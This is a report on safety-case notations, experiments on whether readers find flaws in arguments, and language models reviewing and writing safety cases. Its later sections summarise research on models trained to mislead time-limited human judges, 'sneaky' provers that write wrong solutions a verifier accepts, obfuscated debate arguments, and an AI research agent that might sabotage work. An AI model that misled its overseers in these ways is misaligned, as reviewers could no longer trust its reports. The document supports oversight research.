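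The team left formal fallacies out of its checklist because software can check purely deductive arguments. Oddly, it also left out "drawing the wrong conclusion", which reviewer A had found three times in the aircraft separation case. To test whether the checklist helps, the researchers planned to give students and professional engineers a mixture of good and fallacious arguments, and to compare people who had the checklist with people who didn't.

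### Does GSN help people catch errors?

*Explication and evaluation of general safety requirements using GSN* (Kakimoto, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2016) tested GSN with people looking for errors. The researchers started from NASA's safety requirements for computers that control hazards on the International Space Station. One requires the computer to start up in a known, safe state. A reader could take this to mean that the system must be safe once start-up is complete, but safety reviewers also expect it to be safe during start-up. The researchers redrew the requirements in GSN and added interpretations like this one from earlier Japanese spacecraft projects.

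Twenty technical staff at JAXA, Japan's space agency, then reviewed an invented hazard report about a cargo spacecraft. They had up to 40 minutes to find the errors and correct the proposed countermeasures. Ten used the GSN version of the requirements and ten used the ordinary text.

| | GSN version | Ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Minutes taken | 38.4 | 33.7 |

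The difference in correct answers was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the diagrams helped. The GSN group had explanations that the other group never saw, and these might have worked just as well in prose. The GSN was also guidance for checking another document, not the argument under review. The paper also reports inconsistent numbers. It gives the improvement as 26% in one place and 23% in another, and a later table lists the GSN group's average as 2.78.

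The people who read the ordinary text rated their own performance higher than the GSN group did, although they had done worse. In the GSN group, self-ratings correlated with actual performance at 0.55 for finding errors and 0.66 for correcting them. In the other group, the correlations were −0.25 and 0.15. With ten people, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so only the 0.66 qualifies. If the pattern is real, though, directors should be wary of feeling reassured by a short, clear text.

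A notation may also affect the person who writes the argument. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the argument's structure. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs, writing as a BlackBerry QNX engineer, cited this work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. He attributes this to GSN users setting out to find an argument that the system is safe.

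The company's own experience supports this. For its 2018 safety case, engineers recorded doubts and tried to eliminate them, and they found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted code for review. When the people writing the earlier cases asked whether programmers followed this rule, the answer was always yes. When they asked instead whether anyone could remember a time when programmers *hadn't* followed it, some programmers said that revised code didn't always come with new results. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

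This wasn't a controlled experiment. The company had already written safety cases for the same product in six different years, and nobody did another review using the old method for comparison. Hobbs says ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes. But a director can ask for exceptions whatever notation the safety case uses.

### Tables and text against diagrams

Researchers have studied security documents much more thoroughly than safety cases. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues compared a table with a diagram that contained the same information about threats, weaknesses, possible harm and countermeasures. The table followed a template from NIST, the US standards body. The diagram was in CORAS, a graphical notation for risks, and CORAS's designers drew it, so the comparison was fair to the notation.

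In one study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil each used either the table or the diagram. In another, 83 people in Italy, all students or recent graduates, used both, with a different scenario for each. They had about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a particular incident could harm. Many questions had several correct answers, so the researchers measured both how many of a reader's answers were correct (precision) and how many of the correct answers the reader found (recall):

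| | Table | Diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, 69 students | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Recall, 69 students | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Precision, 83 students and graduates | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Recall, 83 students and graduates | 0.88 | 0.68 |

In the larger study, readers of the diagram therefore missed about 3 in every 10 correct answers, and readers of the table about 1. The table kept its lead on harder questions that required people to combine several facts. (In one of the five groups, 21 Brazilian undergraduates, the differences were not statistically significant.)

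Most participants knew little about security, as a company director would, but they had usually studied software diagrams, which most directors have not. This makes it more surprising that they did better with tables. A likely reason is that the table repeated information so that each row held everything about one attack. The table also had column headings, and readers could search or filter it. In the smaller study, 64% of the table's readers used search or filters, while 50% of the diagram's readers used search.

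Looking things up is part of checking a safety case. An auditor who wants to find every claim that depends on A1, the assumption about versions, needs high recall, because a missed claim may be the one that fails. But nobody asked these readers whether the risk assessment was good, so a reader could score full marks while accepting a list of threats with an obvious gap.

Other experiments that Labunets and colleagues summarise had mixed results:

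- Hoisl and colleagues (2014) compared ordinary language, a diagram and a fully structured text for describing software tests. Their tasks included finding errors. People using ordinary language were faster and more accurate.
- Sharafi and colleagues (2013) found that people understood software requirements equally well from text and from diagrams. The diagrams took considerably longer, but people preferred them anyway.
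- Stålhane and Sindre, in a series of experiments, found that written descriptions helped people identify threats from what users do, while diagrams of messages inside the system were better for threats from its internal workings.
- Grøndahl and colleagues (2011) studied 57 IT professionals and students, who preferred diagrams with some text in them to purely graphical ones.

Readers' preference for a notation is a poor guide to how well they understand it. Two earlier studies by Labunets's team compared whole methods of assessing security risks. Participants thought the visual methods were more effective, although they produced similar results with the non-visual ones. So a regulator can't find out whether directors can check an argument in GSN by asking whether they like it.

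### What training changes

Heavner and Holloway worried that newcomers to a diagram have to learn its symbols before they can follow the argument. Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues tested something close to this with 196 students in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions* (2012). The 155 students in Eindhoven and Berlin had learned to read flow charts of business processes. The other 41, in Sydney, came from many courses and had no such training.

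Everyone received the same description of how an invented company runs its projects, both as eight diagrams and as eight structured texts. They answered six factual questions before reading either version, again after the first and again after the second. These are the average scores out of 6:

| Readers | Read first | Before reading | After one version | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
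| Sydney, untrained | Text (22 people) | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |
| Sydney, untrained | Diagrams (19) | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Eindhoven, trained | Text (55) | 1.78 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| Eindhoven, trained | Diagrams (74) | 1.96 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Berlin, trained | Text (13) | 1.62 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
| Berlin, trained | Diagrams (13) | 1.77 | 2.85 | 2.54 |

The trained readers learned whether they read the text or the diagrams. The untrained readers learned from the text, but their gain from the diagrams was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Ottensooser and colleagues conclude that people should learn a diagram notation before they have to use it at work.

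The evidence for this sensible advice is weaker than it looks. In a direct comparison, the difference between untrained readers' gains from text and from diagrams was not statistically significant. The trained and untrained students also attended different universities in different countries, so differences other than training may have affected their results. And because no control group answered the questions repeatedly without reading anything, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

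The order of reading seems to have mattered too. Untrained readers who began with the text learned a lot more from the diagrams afterwards and finished with the highest average score of any group, while those who began with the diagrams gained almost nothing from the text. A director who receives a safety case in both forms might therefore want to read the text first. But even the best group averaged fewer than four correct answers out of six, and the questions covered only the document's contents, not whether its argument made sense.

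One result fits Holloway's belief that some people are better off with words. Students who had read many novels in the past year gained more from the text and less from the diagrams than other students did.

Safety arguments have features that business processes lack, such as and-links, or-links and objections. Attack-defence trees have all three. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) uses the theft of the *Mona Lisa* as an example. The thief can enter the Louvre through a door or a window, which is an or-link. An alarm protects the door, much as a defeater answers a claim. To disable the alarm, the thief needs both a username and a password, which is an and-link.

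Twenty-five computer science students, researchers and professors watched a training video and then did three kinds of task. Four-fifths of them had no previous education in the notation. Their average score was about 77%, made up as follows:

| Task | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| True-or-false questions about trees labelled only with letters | 78% |
| Yes-or-no questions about trees for familiar crimes | 91% |
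| Changing a tree to fit a new situation | 61% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing alone would get about half of the true-or-false questions right. Someone who knew 57% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 78%. Two of the researchers, who were experts in the notation, had set 60% as the benchmark for sufficient understanding, and the score for changing trees was not significantly above it.

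The 91% score may partly reflect common sense, because the trees were about robbing a bank account, opening a safe and burgling a house. A reader who misremembers a symbol can still work out that a burglar needs only one way in. A director reading about a language model that hides its abilities can rely much less on common sense, so the score for the lettered trees is probably a better guide to how well the director would do. The participants were academics in computing, and the experiment did not compare the trees with any other notation. The result therefore shows that computing academics can learn most of the symbols from a video, but not that a tree is easier to check than text.

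### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave lay readers a safety argument and asked them to find its faults:

| Study | Readers | Document | Did they look for faults? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenwell and colleagues | Two researchers who knew about fallacies | Safety cases | Yes |
| Kakimoto and colleagues | Space agency staff | Hazard report | Yes |
| Labunets and colleagues | Students and graduates, mostly new to security | Risk assessments | No |
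| Ottensooser and colleagues | Students, 41 of them untrained | Business processes | No |
| Broccia and colleagues | Computing academics and students | Attack-defence trees | No |

Together, these experiments support some modest advice. Tables are better than diagrams for finding all the facts of one kind. People who haven't learned a diagram notation should also have a text version, and should probably read it first. A short lesson can teach computing students and academics most of a notation's symbols, but using the notation in a new situation is harder. We don't know whether any format helps a director notice a missing warrant.

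An experiment could test how well readers find flaws by planting faults in a safety argument. In an argument with 40 steps, the researchers might spoil 10 by deleting a warrant, changing a term's meaning partway through, making two claims support each other, or attaching test results for an old version of the system. Independent experts would first confirm that the other 30 steps were sound. The researchers would then count false alarms as well as faults found, because a reader who objected to all 40 steps would catch every fault without distinguishing the faulty steps from the sound ones.

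Each version of the argument would have to contain the same statements. If the FAN version had a warrant that the GSN version lacked, the comparison would have the same problem as the JAXA experiment. Testing whether FAN makes authors more likely to *write* the warrant needs a separate experiment, in which some people write arguments and others review them.

Experiments should also control for training, because a lesson on GSN teaches people that a claim needs support as well as what the symbols mean. Some of the prose readers should therefore get an equally long lesson on checking arguments, without the symbols. This gives four groups, who read either prose or GSN, with or without a lesson. The participants should be people who might have to judge a safety case, such as company directors, officials and general auditors.

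An experiment comparing formats would need more readers than most of these studies had. Suppose readers find 5 of the 10 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one fault between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 64 people per group, or 256 for four groups. With ten people per group, as at JAXA, a format would have to help readers find about 2.6 more faults for the experiment to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

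The researchers should also record how confident readers are and whether they would accept the safety case. A few of the planted faults should require technical knowledge to find, such as a proxy task that a skilled hacker would recognise as impossible. Directors can't be expected to find those faults, but they should get credit for marking the faulty step as one for an expert to check.

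## Language models as reviewers and authors of safety arguments

One careful reader misses many faults, and few companies can spare four person-months of expert time for every safety case. Researchers have therefore tried giving parts of the work to language models:

| Job | Input | Prompt | Output | How researchers scored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converting prose into a notation | A passage of argument | A series of questions, such as which statements support the conclusion | Statements and the links between them | By hand on textbook arguments, and on standard datasets |
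| Reviewing | A GSN safety case written out as text | One review criterion, sometimes with steps to follow and an example | A mark from 1 to 5, with faults and suggested repairs | One researcher rated every review |
| Proposing defeaters | Part of a safety case | Background information, generic doubts or specific challenges | Objections stating what is wrong, where and why | Two reviewers marked each part from 0 to 2 |

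### Converting prose into a notation

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) split the conversion into small steps in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*. The model lists the statements in a text and picks out the main conclusion. Then, for each statement, it looks for others that support or attack it. In later prompts, the model separates premises that work only together (and-links) from independent reasons, supplies unstated premises, and distinguishes attacks on a claim from attacks on a step of reasoning.

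One example argues that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would drop out and the college board wants their fees. The model added two unstated premises, that the board will act to stop students from failing and that the teacher has to do what the board demands. Both are warrants, and a reader who knows nothing about the college can see that the teacher might refuse.

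The model also corrected a garbled sentence. In the original, any failure "would result in the students failing to drop out of the course". In the model's version, failing students would cause them to drop out. The writer surely meant this, but the finished diagram doesn't show that the text was changed. A converter could just as easily tidy up a real mistake in a safety case before any reviewer saw it.

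Circular arguments are a bigger problem. The system can't draw a loop, because it only searches for support among statements it hasn't yet placed, and it merges leftover statements that support each other. Suppose a developer argues that the filter is reliable because the log of missed requests is complete, and that the log is complete because the filter is reliable. The diagram would show a one-way link or a single statement, hiding one of the easiest faults for a reader to spot. A converter for reviewers should draw the loop and flag it.

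Link types can also be confused. Pirozelli and colleagues use "convergent" in their text for premises that each support a conclusion independently, but the caption of their main example uses it for premises that support a conclusion jointly.

Conversion is easier when the author has already labelled the claims and evidence. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) describes an online tool that turns structured prose into a GSN diagram and writes the matching text as the user draws one, so a company director could have both versions. The team tested how well the tool recognises standard argument patterns, but not whether the diagram and the text have the same meaning.

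As *GroundWork* (2026) points out, authors often leave warrants unstated, so a model has to reconstruct them. It may do this well. *WarrantScore* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2024) in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants GPT-4 wrote and 45.5% of those people wrote. The experts could accept a warrant without believing it, but it had to explain the link between the evidence and the claim fully, be more than trivial, and be necessary for the claim to follow.

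In the Model M example, a language model could write warrant W1 (that a model with the skill would have solved more than 2 of the tasks) in seconds, even if the developer had never considered how a skilled model would score. A reader should therefore ask who wrote each warrant and whether the developer accepts it.

### Reviewing GSN safety cases

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four GSN arguments. The arguments covered a lane management system, the part of a self-driving car that predicts movement, a drug infusion pump and a messaging server. Each review applied one of the four GSN review steps. The models produced 960 reviews, using three versions of the prompt and five runs of each.

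The shortest prompt only described the criterion. A longer one included instructions to identify each fault, explain it and suggest a repair. The longest also included an example review of another safety case. The longer prompts produced clearly better reviews.

The researchers had no answer key, so they couldn't count how many faults the models found or how often they agreed with an expert reviewer. Instead, two of them agreed on guidelines after rating a sample, and one then rated every review. The averages below are for the longest prompt, across all four models, and 1 is the best possible score:

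| Review step | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Well-formedness | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Expressive sufficiency | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Criticism and defeat | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The models' criticism of substance was the most informative of all but much less useful than their criticism of form, so a director who takes detail as a sign of quality may overrate it.

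Even when checking form, the models made mistakes that a short program would avoid. In the infusion pump argument, several pairs of elements share a label. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicates in one review, but the models reliably found only about half. Gemini reported that two goals labelled G3 both lacked evidence, although one had plenty.

Under expressive sufficiency, the models' objections were often about supporting documents they hadn't been given. An objection from DeepSeek-R1 that Yu and colleagues present as a success has a similar problem. The objection is that if a set of test logs doesn't cover both the design and the operation of the self-driving system, the logs may not support the claims about both. This is true, but the model hadn't seen the logs, and the same objection would apply to almost any evidence that supports two claims.

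The models also disagreed about how good the safety cases were. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance, their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in 9 of 12 comparisons.

All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do much better. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a sound argument to create their own answer key, as in the experiment proposed for human readers. The test would cost far less with models because researchers wouldn't have to recruit 256 directors.

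### Proposing defeaters

Early work tested whether models could answer questions about the notation. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what kinds of defeater there are. Two experts rated its answers 1.40 on average, where 1 meant totally correct, and the researchers compared this to a grade of A. Correctly defining an "undercutting defeater" does not show that a model can find one, and the team left real safety cases for later.

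In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Viger, Murphy and colleagues gave GPT-4 parts of two large safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The model produced 172 defeaters. One was that the collider relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss, and that this system might fail. A reviewer would give this defeater 2 out of 2 for identifying what was wrong and where, but only 1 for explaining why, because the reason given applies to any equipment.

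Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the two reviewers' marks and calculated how far they agreed beyond chance:

| Safety case | What | Where | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The reviewers hardly agreed on whether the reasons for GPT-4's objections were good. A director who receives 100 objections from a model therefore can't assume that two experts would sort them the same way.

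Rohlinger and colleagues tried to solve this by training a program on defeaters that the reviewers had marked alike. They report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84, but they seem to count the program as correct if it matches either reviewer. When one reviewer gives a defeater 1 and the other gives it 2, a program that always answers 2 can't be wrong. Theirs came close to always giving the top mark for "why", which it gave to 40 of the 42 defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about in one case and 46 of 50 in the other. This makes the program consistent, but not necessarily a good judge of objections.

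They also cite a 2025 critique by Graydon, who found that this kind of research often treats hazards and equipment failures as defeaters. Finding hazards and failures is useful, but it is different from finding a flaw in the reasoning, and a generic search for them may not replace a proper safety analysis.

### Models as authors

Models can also write the whole safety case. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026), a model searched a company's documents about its wildfire monitoring system and wrote 70 arguments in CAE meant to show that the system met the EU's cybersecurity rules. Of the 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a source.

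A citation gives the reader something to check, but it doesn't show that the source supports the claim. The researchers are careful to call their figure a measure of traceability. They suggest that the other 49 pieces of evidence reveal gaps in the company's documents. A reader should treat those 49 pieces as unsupported claims until someone finds a source for them.

The same study gives a reason not to let one model approve another's work. The researchers trained or prompted smaller models to check whether a statement supported a claim, and highlighted the words that had most influenced each decision. The company's product owner gave the worst set of explanations an average of 1.94 out of 5. A language model acting as judge gave the same set 3.27. (The product owner was also one of the paper's authors, so his or her ratings aren't independent either.)

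Models may also structure safety arguments differently from people. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety cases with human ones for the same systems. They report that GPT-4o recovered 75% to 99% of the human authors' statements but far fewer of the links between them, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50.

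The figure for statements is doubtful. The paper describes pairing each human statement with one of GPT-4o's, with no minimum similarity. GPT-4o could therefore score well just by writing enough statements, and the average similarity was very low. The comparison of links uses the same pairs, so it doesn't show which links GPT-4o got wrong.

The more convincing result is that a program could distinguish human-written safety cases from those written by GPT-4o, with an F1 score of about 0.94. An auditor could use such a program to decide which arguments need closer attention, but human-written arguments can be bad too.

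### Persuading readers who can't check

A complete set of warrants, citations and answered objections used to be some evidence that the developer had thought about the argument, because writing one took a long time. A language model can now produce such a set as easily for a false claim as for a true one.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result shows that AI can get an auditor to approve an invalid argument, since someone who donates to charity hasn't made a mistake. But an auditor who can't inspect the evidence has to rely on how convincing the argument sounds, and AI systems are good at making arguments sound convincing.

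In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. People accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained this way, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks.

One possible safeguard is to have a second model argue the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge hadn't read. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

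A safety case usually has only one author, so it is less like a debate between opposing advisers than like consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer and may be wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate and consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used AI advisers in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and also found that debate worked better, for claims about COVID-19.

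*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than when answering alone if they lacked a text that the debaters had, but the results on other tasks were mixed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have since proposed a form of debate for arguments whose flaw nobody can locate, but they support it with mathematics, not experiments.

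Another approach is to train models to write arguments that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in ways a weaker model could verify. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. As training continued, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Clear steps therefore helped readers when the author was trying to be right, but a reader of a safety case doesn't know whether its author was trying to be right or to mislead.

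Argument maps may offer some protection. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people a model's reasoning as either text or an interactive map of premises, conclusions and objections. Unlike in the JAXA experiment, neither group had extra information, because both versions came from the same argument.

On verbal problems, the map helped people trust the model when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong, especially on harder questions, but they found it more tiring and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, the map made their judgements worse, though they liked it more. A safety argument is mostly verbal, so the result on verbal problems is encouraging for structured notations, but the participants were solving short reasoning problems, not reviewing a safety case.

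None of these safeguards has been shown to work on a full safety case. Debate seems the most promising for a director, and OpenAI's plan to have a second person write a dissent is a step towards it. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges could rely on quotations that a program had checked against the story. A director would have the same protection only if the dissenter had access to the developer's test records and someone independent confirmed that the records were complete.

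## What a notation cannot show about substance

Suppose the developer of Model M defines its terms, writes out the warrants W1 to W5, marks the or-link and answers every recorded objection, and a program confirms that C0 follows from the premises. A reviewer could then find no fault with the argument's form. C0 could still be false, because an author can make any step valid by adding a premise, even a false one.

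### Clear statements that are false

Before the Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, someone had graded the danger of an explosion in the compartment where the fire started as "improbable". The head of the aircraft's project team later said that a higher grade would have led to further action, according to Army Technology. The grade was acceptable as a statement because it was short and either true or false, and it would have fitted into a GSN goal or a FAN premise.

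An outsider who can't judge such a statement can still ask what people would have noticed by now if it were false. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the duct that probably ignited the fuel had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. These records would have cast doubt on "improbable", but the outsider would have had to know to ask about leaks and ducts.

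### Hazards that nobody listed

Tim Kelly warned about GSN diagrams that pair the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" with a reference to the hazard log. His complaint, which Haddon-Cave repeats, is that the real story behind the log is often less straightforward. The word "identified" also means the goal would be true if the engineers had identified only one hazard and dealt with it, or had identified none. A hazard that nobody thought of isn't in the diagram, so the diagram looks the same whether or not such a hazard exists.

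A reader can instead look at how the developer searched for hazards. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, none of the people who flew or maintained them had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recommended giving such people a major role. A director can check who took part without understanding aircraft. For Model M, a director could ask whether anyone who handles real misuse of product P had seen the list of risks. A thorough search makes a missing hazard less likely, but can't rule one out.

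A safety case's author sometimes leaves out a harm on purpose. Feakins and colleagues discuss an AI safety framework that covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under this definition, a model that flatters its users and worsens their prejudices may fall outside the safety case. They ask whether a badly specified training goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions in damage, and who decides. Engineers can estimate the damage, but those estimates don't determine where the threshold should be.

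### Evidence that is real but misleading

In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a summary of his review, Haddon-Cave attributes the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway to its 30 years of successful flights. But the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s, its age was causing maintenance problems, and the fuel probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling. The 30 years of flights were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed for the safety of an old aircraft under heavy use. A reader could have asked whether the conditions had changed, but would have needed an engineer to say how much the changes mattered.

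Selection is harder to detect. In the earlier example of Good's measure, an unskilled model had an 80% chance of scoring 2 or less on the proxy tasks and a skilled one had 10%, a ratio of 8 in favour of C1. Now suppose that the developer ran the tests five times, independently, and reported only the lowest score:

```
Skilled model scores 2 or less at least once:    1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41
Unskilled model scores 2 or less at least once:  1 - 0.2^5 = 1.00
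Ratio:                                           about 2.4
```

The developer could still truthfully write "M solved 2 of the 20 proxy tasks". The remedy is to make developers announce their tests in advance and publish every run, so that a reader can compare the published runs with the announced tests. This works only if someone can confirm that there were no other runs, which Tang says even an expert outsider can't currently do.

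### Flaws that nobody can locate

In all of these examples, an expert could eventually point to the bad premise, but in some arguments even an expert can't find it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They called this an obfuscated argument.

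Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that a standard test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

```
1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.
```

The opponent knows that line 1 or line 2 must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also find the factors, and that is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because factoring is well known to be difficult. The arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

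A dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest person would say. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this with each new subclaim. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

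Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one of an argument's 200 steps is false and a director checks 10 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. A long honest argument looks much the same, because its author also can't prove that all the unchecked steps are right. One of the honest physics arguments had reached about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

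Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write a reasonably short argument for it that a layperson could verify. Part of their confidence comes from having seen many similar cases. Reviewers who accept only safety arguments made of simple steps that non-specialists can check could therefore reject a good engineer's judgement and accept an obfuscated argument.

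Barnes and Christiano suggest trusting an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the second idea into rules. A "prover" divides a claim into subclaims, and an "estimator" gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. Under the older rules, a critic who knew an argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw would lose.

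The new rules also reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent subclaims, all of them necessary, fails this test. If each subclaim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 90%, but at 99% each it is only 37%. Long safety cases made mostly of and-links have the same weakness. A programmer who supplies many overlapping tests of the same code has a more stable argument, because no single test has to be conclusive.

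The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average without using much more computation than a dishonest prover. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The corrected version is dated July 2026, about a year after the paper first appeared.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes the absence of obfuscated arguments among its key assumptions. The sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch at least shows readers where to look, but a reader who finds the assumption still can't tell whether it is true.

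### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

The fatal Nimrod hazard was on the list, not hidden in a long chain of reasoning. It was one of the hazards the contractor, BAE Systems, had left open. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is largely about why nobody acted on it.

The Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years to produce it at a cost of £400,000. About 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with when officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards it had left open. A notation with a compulsory marker for unfinished parts would have made the open hazards harder to conceal, but someone would still have had to look for the marker and refuse to sign.

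In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen failings of military safety cases. For example, the cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked how the documents were produced instead of what they contained. He was also wary of GSN. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort. Kelly, who developed the notation, similarly warned that elaborate diagrams could make authors and readers overconfident.

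Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with short "risk cases" written in-house. The name was meant to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, however, the ministry has since considered and rejected risk cases. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable if people use them properly.

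### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem comes from the purpose of a safety case, not just from careless use. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so anyone who writes one starts with a conclusion to defend. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her criticism as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one has already decided.

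Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that this risk is credible. BlackBerry QNX's experience supports that view, since the company found new problems once it looked for doubts. Habli and colleagues reject some of the other criticisms, such as the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that Leveson gives too much space to the Nimrod and hasn't shown that safety cases don't work, though he adds that she may not have been trying to. We can't tell from one notorious failure how often the method fails or whether it works elsewhere, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few safety activities have good evidence of their effectiveness.

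Recording defeaters guards against confirmation bias, but less well if everyone who could suggest a defeater already believes the system is safe.

### Expert judgement behind the formal argument

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, doubts that making an argument formal frees it from expert judgement. He thinks an assurance case should move reliance on judgement to questions that people can judge well, but observes that in practice authors often invoke "expert judgement" at the hardest points. For example, a regulator may have test results, proofs and records of how the developer worked, but no scientific rule for how much each should count. An expert then decides how much each counts, and may not be able to explain how they decided.

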